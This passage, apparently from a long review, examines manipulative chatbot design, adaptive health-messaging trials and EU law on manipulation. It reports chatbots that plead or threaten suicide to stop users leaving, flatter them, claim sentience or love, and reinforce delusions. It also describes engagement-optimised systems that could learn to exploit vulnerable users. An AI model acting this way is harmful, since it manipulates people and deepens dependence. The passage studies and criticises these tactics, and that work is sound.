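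Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interfaces that serve the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. Their study doesn't show how common these patterns are. They recruited through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and approached people who had already posted about their experiences. People are more likely to post about an extreme experience, such as a companion threatening suicide, than an ordinary one. The prompts may also have favored unusual experiences, because they asked for memorable moments.

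Chen and Hiniker mention a feature in the app Nika AI that follows an explicit rule. Once a conversation passes fifty exchanges, the companion writes a journal entry about it, including how it felt. The software counts messages and treats a long conversation as a sign of involvement, so it can respond with a display of feeling without modeling the user's mood.

Much of the attachment forms without such tactics. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which also deals with young adults, participants said they became more invested because the companion was always available, took little effort, and spared them the guilt of burdening other people. One described chatting with hers from when she woke up until she fell asleep. A company would earn as much from this use as from use prolonged by pleading. But the user got something she wanted, so it is less clear what, if anything, was done to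 her that counts as manipulation. A companion that begs her to stay when she wants to stop is fairly clearly manipulating her, but it is hard to find a tactic to object to in one that is merely pleasant at all hours, even though she may come to rely on it just as heavily.

### Catalogs of conversational tactics

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organization in Washington, has tried to catalog the dark patterns in chatbot conversations beyond goodbyes. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) went through existing lists of dark patterns, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples in current products. They identified 37 patterns in five areas.

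| Area | An example |
|---|---|
| Data and memory | Meta AI promised a tester that it "won't tell a soul" a secret, although employees of chatbot companies may read chat logs |
| Misleading information | Replika presents its chatbot as "a companion that truly cares" |
| Engagement at the expense of autonomy | ChatGPT ended a reply by offering to reveal something if the user wanted to hear it |
| False social and emotional connection | A companion app called Cute AI pleaded with a user not to "leave cruelly" |
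| Monetization | Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that the user could not view, and then brought up the paid version |

The ChatGPT example has the same form as the most effective reply in the farewell experiment, though ChatGPT is a general assistant rather than a romantic companion app. Joshi and colleagues also describe a message that ChatGPT shows after long sessions, suggesting a break. The message is useful, but its design makes it easy to ignore. The button for continuing is large and black, while the option to stop is a line of plain text that reads "This was helpful", and it isn't obvious what clicking it does.

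Like Gray and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues count a design as a dark pattern whether or not anyone intended it. They argue that this definition suits chatbots because developers can't fully predict what a chatbot will write. The definition also includes some doubtful cases. When they asked about furniture for a particular style of home, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions and the budget. Joshi and colleagues classify this as extracting personal data, although any furniture shop would ask the same questions. In another test, ChatGPT offered to interpret a user's lab results and advised leaving out the name and ID number. They list this as an example of exploiting someone under stress. They acknowledge that such questions can be helpful, but worry about the cumulative effect of persistent questioning.

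The catalog doesn't measure how often each pattern occurs. Its examples are single exchanges or press reports, and another attempt might produce a different reply. Two of its 37 patterns come close to the adaptive systems that worry people most. One is adapting persuasion to the individual, for example by reusing techniques that worked on that person before. The other is targeting users when they are vulnerable, such as by showing them an advertisement when they feel low. Joshi and colleagues describe the first only as a risk, and write that they have no evidence of companies doing the second. They add that a system optimized for engagement could end up doing the second anyway, by drawing on what users have confided.

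### Benchmarks

A benchmark puts the same questions to every model, so it can supply the numbers that a catalog lacks. *DarkBench* (2025) covers six kinds of dark pattern, including sycophancy and bias towards the developer's own brand. The researchers described each pattern, wrote some prompts meant to elicit it, and had language models generate similar ones, for a total of 660. They tested 14 models on these prompts and used other language models to judge the answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that warn users about manipulation, reports that dark patterns appeared in roughly half of the DarkBench conversations.

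The prompts are adversarial, so the figure of one half measures how often a model is manipulative when a prompt invites it. The figure is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't estimate how often chatbots manipulate people in everyday use. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before, and their developers have released several generations since.

A fixed list of prompts can also miss a chatbot that misbehaves only with vulnerable people, as standard tests did in the training experiments on simulated users. Later benchmarks are designed to be closer to real use. *AI Watchdog* describes one called ImpactBench, which runs longer adversarial conversations with simulated users and scores what happens to the user as well as what the model writes. Simulated users react as their designers expect, so these outcomes still need to be checked against those of real people.

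### Which tactics people recognize

Benchmarks also do not measure whether users notice dark patterns. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with one reply that used a dark pattern and one that did not. Participants said which reply they preferred, whether anything seemed wrong and, if so, who was to blame.

Participants readily spotted replies that broke strong social norms, such as a chatbot pretending to have professional authority or starting sexual role-play. They also noticed commercial motives, intrusive questions and overconfidence. They often missed flattery, politeness and wordiness, or took them for normal chatbot behavior, particularly when they were concentrating on a task or trusted the AI more than themselves. Some people who recognized a tactic didn't mind it, because they found the reply comforting, convenient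 or fun. Participants disagreed about whether to blame the company, the model or the users themselves.

This is a small study, and it showed neutral replies next to manipulative ones, which makes the difference much easier to notice than it would be in everyday use. Outside the study, people probably overlook the missed tactics more often than the results suggest. The results agree with the farewell experiments and the work on websites in that people resist tactics that feel rude but mostly don't resist those that resemble good service. On websites, for example, people easily avoided confirmshaming but overlooked preselected boxes.

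Disclosure rules often aim to inform users rather than to prevent manipulation. In Karpas's interview, Luria says that very few users are unaware that they are talking to an AI, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. A reminder that Jessie is software would have done little for the participants who were polite to her, because they already knew.

### Heavy use and loneliness

Records of real conversations can show how people use chatbots over long periods, without anyone having to pose as a user. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the logs of people who had very long exchanges with chatbots, some of them tens of thousands of messages within months. A delusional spiral is a conversation in which the chatbot keeps reinforcing a false belief, such as that the user has found a formula that will change the world. The researchers labeled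 the messages and tested which labels predicted how much longer a conversation would continue.

Conversations continued more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. Conversations also tended to be longer when the chatbot claimed to be sentient or told users that they or their ideas had some grand significance. If a company trained a chatbot to prolong conversations, its own data would contain these correlations, and the chatbot might learn to tell users it loves them.

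The correlations don't show that declarations of love keep people talking. Someone who has already decided to spend the night chatting is more likely to become romantic and to draw a romantic reply. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the chatbot's behavior at random, as De Freitas and colleagues did with farewells, but few ethics committees would approve such an experiment on delusions.

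The evidence on loneliness raises the same difficulty. Joshi and colleagues cite research, some of it by De Freitas, in which chatbots made people less lonely. They also cite a 2025 study by Fang and colleagues that linked extensive use to more loneliness and greater dependence. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomized trial in which, for some groups, investing in an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with other people. These findings can all be true, since a daily chat may cheer up someone who has nobody to talk to, while six hours a day leaves little time to meet anyone. But lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot for six hours, so a link between heavy use and loneliness is good evidence of harm only if the researchers set how much people used the chatbot.

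*Social Junk Food* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, reports on a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* led by Yutong Zhang of Stanford. The paper found that the users who confided most in their AI companions had the lowest wellbeing, and that the pattern was strongest among those with the fewest people to talk to. The post concludes that confiding in a companion lowers wellbeing. But the comparison it describes is between different users, and people in distress have more to confide. Following the same users over time, or asking some of them to confide less, would better show whether the confiding or the low wellbeing came first.

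It is clearer that some people come to depend on a particular companion, because they grieve when it changes. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users described something like bereavement. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a new study in which some users grieved after a companion's personality update. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one user called it "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond".

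Such attachments give a company leverage that countdown timers do not. Video games sometimes make players pay to keep what they already have, and a companion app could do the same by threatening to delete a companion's memories unless its user upgrades. Some users mourned GPT-4o, which suggests that some people would pay, but Joshi and colleagues have not seen a chatbot company make such a threat.

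## Field trials of systems that adapt to each person

In field trials, a system can observe how people respond and adapt to them over weeks, which audits with new accounts can't test. Most published trials come from health research, where participants have usually signed up because they want to do what the system encourages. The trials provide little direct evidence of manipulation, but some measure how much adapting to each person increases a system's influence on what people do, and a manipulative system would depend on the same increase.

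A trial needs three groups of people to measure that gain. The first receives no messages, the second receives messages chosen at random, and the third receives messages chosen by an algorithm. The difference in outcomes between the first and second groups is the effect of being messaged at all, and the difference between the second and third is the effect of adaptation.

### HeartSteps

Researchers have been developing HeartSteps, a walking app for adults who sit too much, for about a decade. The first version used a wrist tracker and a phone app. According to *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, it suggested taking a walk of about ten minutes or breaking up a spell of sitting, and prompted users to plan the next day's activity. Users chose five times of day, and at each one the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms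 for Policy Generalization* reports that it sent nothing to people who were already walking.

In a six-week trial with 44 adults, a message suggesting activity raised the average number of steps in the next half hour from 253 to 288. The increase, equal to about twenty seconds of walking, narrowly missed statistical significance. Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that a walking suggestion more than doubled people's steps at the start of the trial but had no detectable effect by day 29. This version of the system did not learn from people's responses, so the trial measured only the effect of being messaged.

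The next version used a contextual bandit. Every night, it updated the odds of sending each person more walking suggestions, based on their responses to earlier ones. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the trial's protocol, says that the odds fall when someone stops responding, "to give the individual a break". They can also fall for one situation only, such as weekday afternoons at work. The reward was the logarithm of the steps taken in the next half hour, so going from 100 steps to 200 counted about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

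*Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), an early report on eight users, compared their first week, when the app sent no suggestions, with the weeks that followed. In the later weeks, users took an average of 125 more steps in the half hour after each point when the app decided whether to send a suggestion, and seven of the eight walked more. But the study had no comparison group, so a change in the weather could have produced the same result.

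An algorithm that acts partly at random will treat people differently even if they all respond alike, and its records may then look like personalization. *Did we personalize?* (2023), which uses data from 91 people with high blood pressure who had the learning version, proposes rerunning the algorithm on simulated data to see how much apparent personalization chance would produce.

### DIAMANTE

The DIAMANTE trial came close to having all three groups. In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) report on 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, whose phones counted their steps for 24 weeks. Every group received a weekly question about mood, and the control group received nothing else. The random group also got daily texts, typically one about the previous day's steps ("Yesterday, you walked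 3824 steps") and one encouraging them to walk. In the adaptive group, a bandit algorithm chose the type and time of each text to maximize the person's steps over the coming day, based on their age, gender, depression score, recent steps and earlier messages.

Aguilera and colleagues fitted a straight line to each group's daily step counts. Over the 24 weeks, the fitted daily count rose by 606 steps (19 percent) in the adaptive group, 59 in the random group and 136 in the control group. On these figures, random messages had no benefit and adaptation accounted for the whole effect.

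There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The algorithm changed how many messages people got as well as which ones. The random group received no text about its steps 19.5 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the adaptive group, and the gap for encouraging texts was similar. The adaptive group averaged 2,277 steps on the first day and the control group 3,701, so the adaptive group may have had more room to improve. The statistical analysis allowed for different starting levels but not for different rates of change within a group, which tends to make a difference between groups look more certain than it is. The adaptive group's advantage was clear only among the 63 people who joined through public clinics in San Francisco. Among those who joined online, all three groups walked more, with no significant difference between them.

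### PEARL

A far larger trial, on users of Google's Fitbit activity trackers, found a smaller effect. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes PEARL, a 60-day trial with 13,463 unpaid volunteers. Most of the research team work at Google. A control group received no extra messages, and everyone else got one notification a day, in the morning or the afternoon, from a library of about 155. For one group, the app picked messages at random. For another, it followed a fixed rule based on a survey about what kept the person from exercising. For the last, a bandit chose the theme and the time, and its reward was the percentage change in the person's steps over the next 24 hours from their usual number.

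| Group | Change in daily steps, first month | Change in daily steps, second month |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | +390 | +289 |
| Random messages | +467 | +353 |
| Fixed rule from the survey | +440 | +354 |
| Bandit | +676 | +490 |

In the first month, people who got no messages walked 390 more steps a day than before they enrolled, perhaps because spring was coming or because they had just joined a study about walking. Randomly chosen messages added 77 steps a day, and using the bandit to choose them added another 209, or about two minutes of walking. Most of the messages' effect that month therefore came from adaptation, but more than half of the bandit group's improvement would probably have happened without any messages.

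In the second month, the bandit's lead over random messages shrank to 137 steps and was no longer statistically significant. This was one of four comparisons the researchers had chosen in advance as the trial's main test, and none was significant. The researchers emphasize in the abstract that the bandit still did better than sending no messages in the second month, but that comparison wasn't among the four. The analysis includes only 57 percent of the people who enrolled. The rest withdrew, recorded too little data or turned out to be ineligible, and some may have left because the messages annoyed them.

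Lee and colleagues suggest that the effect faded partly because the algorithm's reward counted only the next day's steps. The reward therefore did not penalize messages that, like clickbait, people would soon tire of.

The trial also gives some evidence of what the bandit adapted to. The most influential facts about a person were how much they had walked before the study, their weight and their age, none of which changes from day to day. Among facts that do change, the previous day's step count mattered most. The bandit sent more afternoon messages and more messages about people's ability to exercise than random selection did. It seems to have learned mainly which messages work on most people, or on certain kinds of people, and much less about what one person needed on a particular day. It had no measure of fatigue or mood, so the trial doesn't show how much a system could gain from measuring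 them.

### StayWell

Adapting the texts to each person added no measurable benefit in a trial of text messages for depression and anxiety. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) reports on StayWell, a 60-day program with 1,121 adults in the final sample. Everyone received a daily text asking them to rate their mood from 1 to 9. One group received nothing else. A second group also got a randomly chosen tip on most days, such as breaking a task into smaller steps, and a third got tips chosen by an algorithm that used the mood rating as its reward.

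Symptoms fell by about a quarter overall, with no significant difference between the groups. The people who got only the question about mood answered it most often. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that rating one's mood every day may help by itself. But people tend to sign up for such programs when they feel bad, and many would have felt better two months later anyway.

The algorithm may have had too little data to learn from. It built a separate model for each person using only that person's replies. Each model had at most about 60 ratings to cover seven options (six kinds of tip or none) at three times of day, or fewer than three ratings per combination on average. PEARL's bandit pooled data from thousands of people. A company with millions of users could do the same, which is one reason small academic trials may underestimate what commercial systems can learn.

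### Adding a language model

A language model can respond to what a person has just written, which a bandit with a fixed set of messages can't do. One trial, described in two papers, compared the two approaches and also combined them. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what users thought, and *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the algorithms.

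Over 28 days, 54 people, most of them young and connected with a university, answered daily questions about their mood, stress and confidence and wrote a few words about their day. One of five systems, chosen at random each day, then sent a message about exercise, which they rated from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Some of the systems used a bandit, an algorithm that learned from these ratings which type of message to send. Fixed messages scored 2.62 when chosen at random and 2.76 when chosen by the bandit. Messages written by GPT-4 Turbo scored 3.79 whether the model or the bandit chose the type of message, and 3.89 when the model could also see the person's recent history.

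Learning which type to send therefore added almost nothing to the ratings, while having a language model write the message added about one point. But the model's messages were longer than the fixed ones, which may have made them seem more personal. Nobody measured whether participants exercised more, and high ratings don't show that they did.

In interviews, nine of the participants said they wanted the reply to reflect what they had written and felt ignored when it didn't, as when someone mentioned the death of a close relative and got a generic message. One participant had told the system things she "wouldn't want to bother like my friends about". This candor was harmless in a study of exercise, but a system designed to sell could use it to work out when a person was easiest to sell to.

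*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured actual behavior, using daily electricity readings and hot-water bills sent in by 233 students living in dormitories in Beijing. Every week for five weeks, all the students received a report on their own use, as text or as an image. One group also got suggestions from a language model, based on each student's profile, recent use and earlier messages. The model placed each suggestion in an everyday situation and put the likely savings in familiar terms.

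Students who received the suggestions cut electricity use by 32.4 percent from their starting level, compared with 14.1 percent for those who received the text report and 16 percent for those who received the image. Hot water use fell by 14.1 percent with the suggestions, 4.3 percent with the text report and 11.5 percent with the image, but these differences could be due to chance. Everyone received messages, so the trial couldn't measure the effect of messaging itself, and changes in the weather may explain part of the savings in all groups.

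The trial also can't show how much of the advantage came from adaptation, because the personalized messages were also richer and more practical than a bare report. The advantage in electricity savings rose from 8.4 percentage points in the first week to 18.3 over the first two weeks, then stayed about level. Using students' responses to earlier messages, which was first possible in the second message, may have helped. But the advantage would probably have kept growing if the system had kept learning about each student. The model cost about $8 per student to run and saved about $2 in utility bills.

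### Duolingo and Uber

Companies run similar systems on far more people than any academic trial, but publish much less about them. Duolingo's reminders are an exception. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (2020), by Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles of Duolingo, describes how an algorithm chooses their wording. It favors wordings that have led more learners to practice, holds back any that a learner has seen recently, and uses some only where they apply, such as those that mention a streak. Compared with another way of choosing reminders, the algorithm increased the number of daily users by 0.5 percent and the share of new users who stayed by 2 percent. These figures don't measure the effect of sending reminders compared with sending none. Although the effect on any one learner is small, a 0.5 percent increase in daily users is valuable to a company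 with millions of learners.

Uber's prompts to drivers are closer to the cases that worry critics of manipulation. In *How Uber Uses Psychological Tricks to Push Its Drivers' Buttons* (2017), Noam Scheiber of *The New York Times* describes a driver who tried to log off and saw a message saying he was $10 away from earning $330. It asked whether he was sure he wanted to go offline, and the button to keep driving was already highlighted. His attempt to leave triggered the message, as with a goodbye to a companion app. The figure was accurate, but the driver had not set $330 as a target. Scheiber's article is reporting, not a trial, so it doesn't show how many extra hours such prompts produced or whether an algorithm learned which targets worked best.

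### Goals, rewards, disclosure and exits

| System | Who chose the goal | What the system rewarded or aimed for | What people knew | How they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMANTE | Researchers set a walking goal with each patient | More steps over the coming day | What the app did and how often it would text | Reply "STOP" or "PARAR" |
| PEARL | Google's researchers, for users who volunteered | A rise in steps over 24 hours | That they were in a study, but not which group they were in | Dismiss the message, turn off notifications or withdraw |
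| Duolingo | Learners chose the language; the company wants daily use | A completed lesson | The reminder; the method is public, but the message doesn't explain it | Turn off reminders |
| Uber | The company | More time on the road | Their earnings, but not why the app chose that target | Tap "Go offline" |

All four systems were easy to stop, and none put up obstacles like Amazon's cancellation pages. Uber's prompt and DIAMANTE's texts would both pass a test that checked only how easily people could stop. They differ mainly in who chose the goal. A DIAMANTE patient who walks more gets something she signed up for, while a driver who stays out for another $10 may be tired and may get home later than he wanted.

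Even in the health trials, the reward was narrower than the goal. DIAMANTE's patients had diabetes and symptoms of depression and presumably wanted to feel better, but the algorithm's reward was based on steps. Aguilera and colleagues also report steps as the outcome and don't say whether anyone's depression or diabetes improved. StayWell used people's own mood ratings as the reward, which was closer to what they wanted, but it had far less data on each person's mood than a tracker collects on steps.

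Most of the trials are weakest on what participants knew. Li and colleagues told students only after the experiment that other versions of the messages existed. Researchers have a good reason to withhold this, since knowing about the other groups could change how people behave, but the trials therefore don't show how well adaptation works on people who understand it. The interviews by Hofer and colleagues suggest that such knowledge matters. After learning how the systems worked, the nine participants lowered their ranking of the messages that the language model had written without a history and raised their ranking of the fixed messages that the bandit had chosen.

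### The case for adaptive help

Some of the best arguments for adaptive systems are about respect for the user. A fixed timer keeps interrupting someone who has ignored it for a month, while HeartSteps sends that person fewer suggestions. People can in effect reduce the suggestions by ignoring them, without having to find a setting. The filter that Karine and Marlin tested in simulations goes further, because it can block messages but never add any.

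PEARL provides evidence that a fixed rule can suit people less well than a bandit algorithm that learns. The rule sent people more messages about the obstacles they had named in the survey, and an especially large share were about their physical surroundings. Those messages got the lowest ratings, and comments suggest that they were often written as if people had sidewalks or stairs that they lacked. Users most often called the bandit's messages relevant and customized, but 11 percent of the control group, who received no messages, also praised how well the study had customized its messages.

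Adaptive help can also reach people who rarely get any. DIAMANTE worked in English and Spanish, and its clearest gains were among patients of public clinics, most of whom had Medicaid, the US health insurance for people on low incomes. A well-timed text costs almost nothing compared with a human coach. In the trial that combined a bandit with a language model, one participant valued the variety because people choosing for themselves would "stick to like one type" of motivation and never learn what else worked for them.

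Adaptation does not automatically reduce unwanted messages, though. The algorithm in the DIAMANTE trial could also choose to send nothing, but it learned to choose that option less often than chance. Its data indicated that texts increased people's step counts, and it received no penalty for sending them.

### Pressure, distress, dependence and regret

None of these trials measured the unpleasant effects of its messages as a main outcome, though several collected some relevant data. PEARL's users gave a thumbs-up to between 79 and 90 percent of the messages they rated, depending on the theme, but a thumbs-down could mean that a message was dull or that it was upsetting. Song and colleagues asked people before and after the trial whether they felt guilty when they didn't exercise. Average guilt fell by 0.68 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but only 28 people answered both times, and the change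 was not significant after a correction for the number of questions. Each person had also received messages from all five systems, so even a clear change would not have shown which system caused it.

Analyses often leave out the participants who could tell researchers the most. In StayWell, 54 people texted "stop", after about 17 days on average, and the researchers excluded them from the results. The trial's safety check looked for words such as "die" or "hurt" in replies. It raised 20 alerts, of which 19 were false alarms, including one triggered by a mention of San Diego. The other came from a participant who mentioned dying in reply to a tip about improving one's mood, and a researcher followed up and sent crisis numbers. A check like this matters, but it can't detect that someone is feeling worse if they never reply.

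A trial could measure how pressured people feel by using the HeartSteps design. The app would randomly choose which kind of message to send, or send none, and at a few random moments ask, "Did anything in the app make you feel pushed today?" Comparing the answers would show how much pressure each kind of message causes, and whether it causes more when the person is tired. The researchers would also have to ask on days without messages and check who had stopped answering.

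Dependence is easiest to see when the system is switched off, which researchers could do for a random half of the users after two months. If those people kept walking, the app had helped them form a habit. If they stopped, they still needed it. That may be fine for a reminder but is more troubling for a companion, particularly if they also felt distressed. Neither DIAMANTE nor PEARL reports what happened to people's steps after the messages ended.

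To measure regret, researchers could show people some of the messages they received, explain how the system chose those messages, and ask whether they would have agreed to being messaged this way. They should ask a similar question before the trial begins, when the system could not yet have influenced the answer.

Averages can hide harm to a few people, and small trials may not include those people at all. Suppose that 2 percent of users react badly to guilt, the share of vulnerable users in the simulated therapy conversations. A group of 55, the size of DIAMANTE's adaptive group, would have a one-in-three chance of including none of them. PEARL's bandit group of nearly 2,000 would include about 40, but if each one's distress rose by 50 points on a 100-point scale, the group's average would rise by only one point. To detect such harm, researchers would need to decide in advance which users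 to analyze separately and enroll enough of them.

Some of this work doesn't need a new trial. DIAMANTE's algorithm had each person's depression score, and one of the texts it could send was "Yesterday, you did not reach your goal". The published results give the overall share of each kind of text, but not whether people with worse depression received more of the discouraging ones. Researchers could check this in the trial's message logs.

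## Tests proposed in law and in company rules

A regulator would often need message logs too, because most rules against manipulation depend on why a system sent a message and how it affected the recipient. In the EU, the AI Act of 2024 prohibits some manipulative AI systems, and other laws cover online interfaces and unfair selling. The US relies on general consumer law and on new state laws about companion chatbots. AI companies have also written rules for their own models.

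### Article 5(1)(a) and a guilt-laden goodbye

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits systems that manipulate or deceive people into harmful decisions. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. Fines for breaking either rule can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which the European Commission published in February 2025 and which doesn't bind courts, explains how the Commission interprets both rules. The Commission wants authorities to read them narrowly, partly because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines.

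Point (a) applies only if a system on the market or in use deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must also materially distort someone's behavior, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. The resulting behavior must cause significant harm to them or to others, or be reasonably likely to. There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behavior and from the behavior to the harm.

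Suppose a regulator brings a case against a companion app whose characters respond to a goodbye by telling the user how much it hurts to be left alone.

The technique is the easiest element to establish. The plea may well be purposefully manipulative, a term the Commission applies to techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence behavior in a way that undermines autonomy. It isn't subliminal, because the user reads it, but the prohibition also covers influence that people notice and can't resist. The plea might also be deceptive, since the chatbot claims to suffer, though the company could reply that adults understand this as fiction.

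The company would also have a weak defense in saying that nobody told the chatbot to plead, because the Commission thinks a system can break the rule without any human intending it to. The Commission mentions manipulation that a system learns from human feedback or from its training data, citing the 2023 paper by Carroll, Chan and colleagues for the latter. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" doesn't count if the company has taken appropriate precautions. A company whose app pleads regularly would struggle to use this exception, since it could repeat the farewell audit on its own product at little cost. The Act also exempts research before release, but not tests in real-world conditions, so a company can't use this exemption to test farewells on its customers.

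Distortion is harder to prove. The Commission requires the effect on behavior to be substantial, but it only has to be likely. In the farewell experiment, people who received a claim of neglect stayed less than half a minute longer than people who received a plain goodbye, and many used the time to say goodbye again. A court could reasonably call that minor. The regulator would have a stronger case with months of data on the same users, showing, for example, that conversations that used to end at 11 p.m. now end at 1 a.m.

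Authorities must normally consider how an average member of the affected group would respond. When the manipulation is personalized, the Commission also allows them to consider particular individuals. This matters for adaptive systems because a chatbot that pleads only with the 2 percent of users who give in has hardly any effect on the average user.

By the Commission's demanding standard, people make an informed decision only if they know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the system may affect their behavior. Hardly any users of an adaptive system know the last of these, because nobody tells them which replies the system has tried and what it learned. But the regulator still has to show that the companion's plea substantially reduced the user's ability to decide. A user who knows that the companion is software and writes a second polite goodbye seems to have most of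 that ability left, while one who lies awake because the companion is "alone" has a good deal less.

The case would most likely fail on the requirement of significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects add up. Short-term, reversible effects may count if they occur frequently. The prohibition can clearly cover companion apps, since one of the guidelines' examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, which could lead to suicidal behavior. But the example assumes that the app causes the harm, and a regulator would have to establish that. Most of the research on heavy use and loneliness can't show which came first, and the company's lawyers would surely point this out.

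The case would be much stronger against a companion that threatens suicide when its user tries to leave, as one did in Chen and Hiniker's interviews. It would also be much stronger against a company that can see from its own records that pleas prolong the sessions of users who complain of exhaustion, and does nothing. For the Commission, it is enough that a chatbot can distort some users' behavior in a significantly harmful way and that its provider has not taken appropriate measures. Hinting at a secret kept people longest in the farewell experiment, but it would make the weakest case because it is hard to identify harm from hearing that a chatbot has one more thing to say.

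### Which vulnerabilities count

Article 5(1)(b) covers any AI system that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It again requires a material distortion of behavior and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. A plea to a 14-year-old might therefore break this rule even if a court didn't consider it manipulative. The Commission also accepts that harm may be significant for a child but less so for an adult.

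The list in point (b) leaves out most of what an adaptive system estimates, including fatigue, grief and the intention to leave. It also omits loneliness, though a lawyer could argue that an isolated person is in a specific social situation. The invented walking app that shames its user on tired evenings exploits a real weakness, but point (b) protects that user only if the weakness comes from age, disability or circumstances such as poverty. Fatigue can still matter under point (a), since the Commission describes manipulative techniques as typically exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people easier to influence.

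### The EU's rules on interfaces

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, complying with other laws, including the Digital Services Act, can help a company show that it complies with Article 5 of the AI Act. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. The rule does not require significant harm, but it applies only to online platforms, which are services such as social networks and marketplaces that spread users' content to the public. It would not normally cover a private conversation with an AI companion. It also excludes practices that EU consumer law or data-protection law already covers.

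The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would fill much of this gap. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 law on misleading and aggressive selling, with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 uses similar wording to the Digital Services Act but applies to every trader with an online interface. Fines for some infringements could reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only a year after entering into force.

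Consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that under the proposal these explicitly include continuing to use a service. This could matter a great deal to companion apps, because a regulator could then challenge a chatbot's plea to stay for prolonging the conversation, without having to show that the user later paid for a subscription.

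The proposal would also blacklist ten designs as unfair in all circumstances, according to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, an Italian news report on a leaked draft. They include making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to join, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, constantly pressing people to change a choice they have made, and sending notifications that falsely suggest someone has contacted them. A message that reads "Luna is waiting for you" might count as such a notification. A companion that keeps begging users to stay after they say goodbye resembles the constant pressure on the list, but a court would have to decide whether a generated reply is part of an interface and how many pleas make the pressure constant.

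The proposal is milder on addictive features. Article 17 covers autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the digital-rights organization European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that it mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation, 58 percent preferred to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, and the experiments on those banners support her concern, since a switch in a settings menu is at least one click away.

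It is also unclear what the switch would do in a companion app. 张 (2026), in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, a Chinese news report, says the draft would let users turn off AI features that simulate a relationship to prolong interaction. The simulated relationship is a companion app's product, so a company might reasonably offer a setting that stops the character from asking people to stay but keeps the rest of its personality.

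The new test of vulnerability is broader than the AI Act's. It covers disability, age and credulity, as well as any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that circumstances can make someone vulnerable. A recent bereavement would probably qualify. It is doubtful that ordinary tiredness or loneliness would, although Domínguez de Olazábal lists exhaustion and loneliness among the states that companies can infer and use. The proposal's impact assessment had favored a general ban on personalized ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising does not include one, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

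DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, argued before the proposal that a new act would duplicate existing law, which already deals with manipulative design, false urgency and addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design but notes that the law hasn't stopped it, since regulators have to prove unfairness through complex assessments. With a blacklist, they only need to show that a company uses a listed design. But an adaptive system can get around any list by learning a tactic that isn't on it, much as the simulated booking assistant switched from lying to discouraging people from traveling. The proposal would let the Commission add patterns without a full legislative process, but algorithms would still learn tactics faster than the Commission could list them.

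*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the proposed KIDS Act on children's online safety are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

### Unfairness and deception in the US

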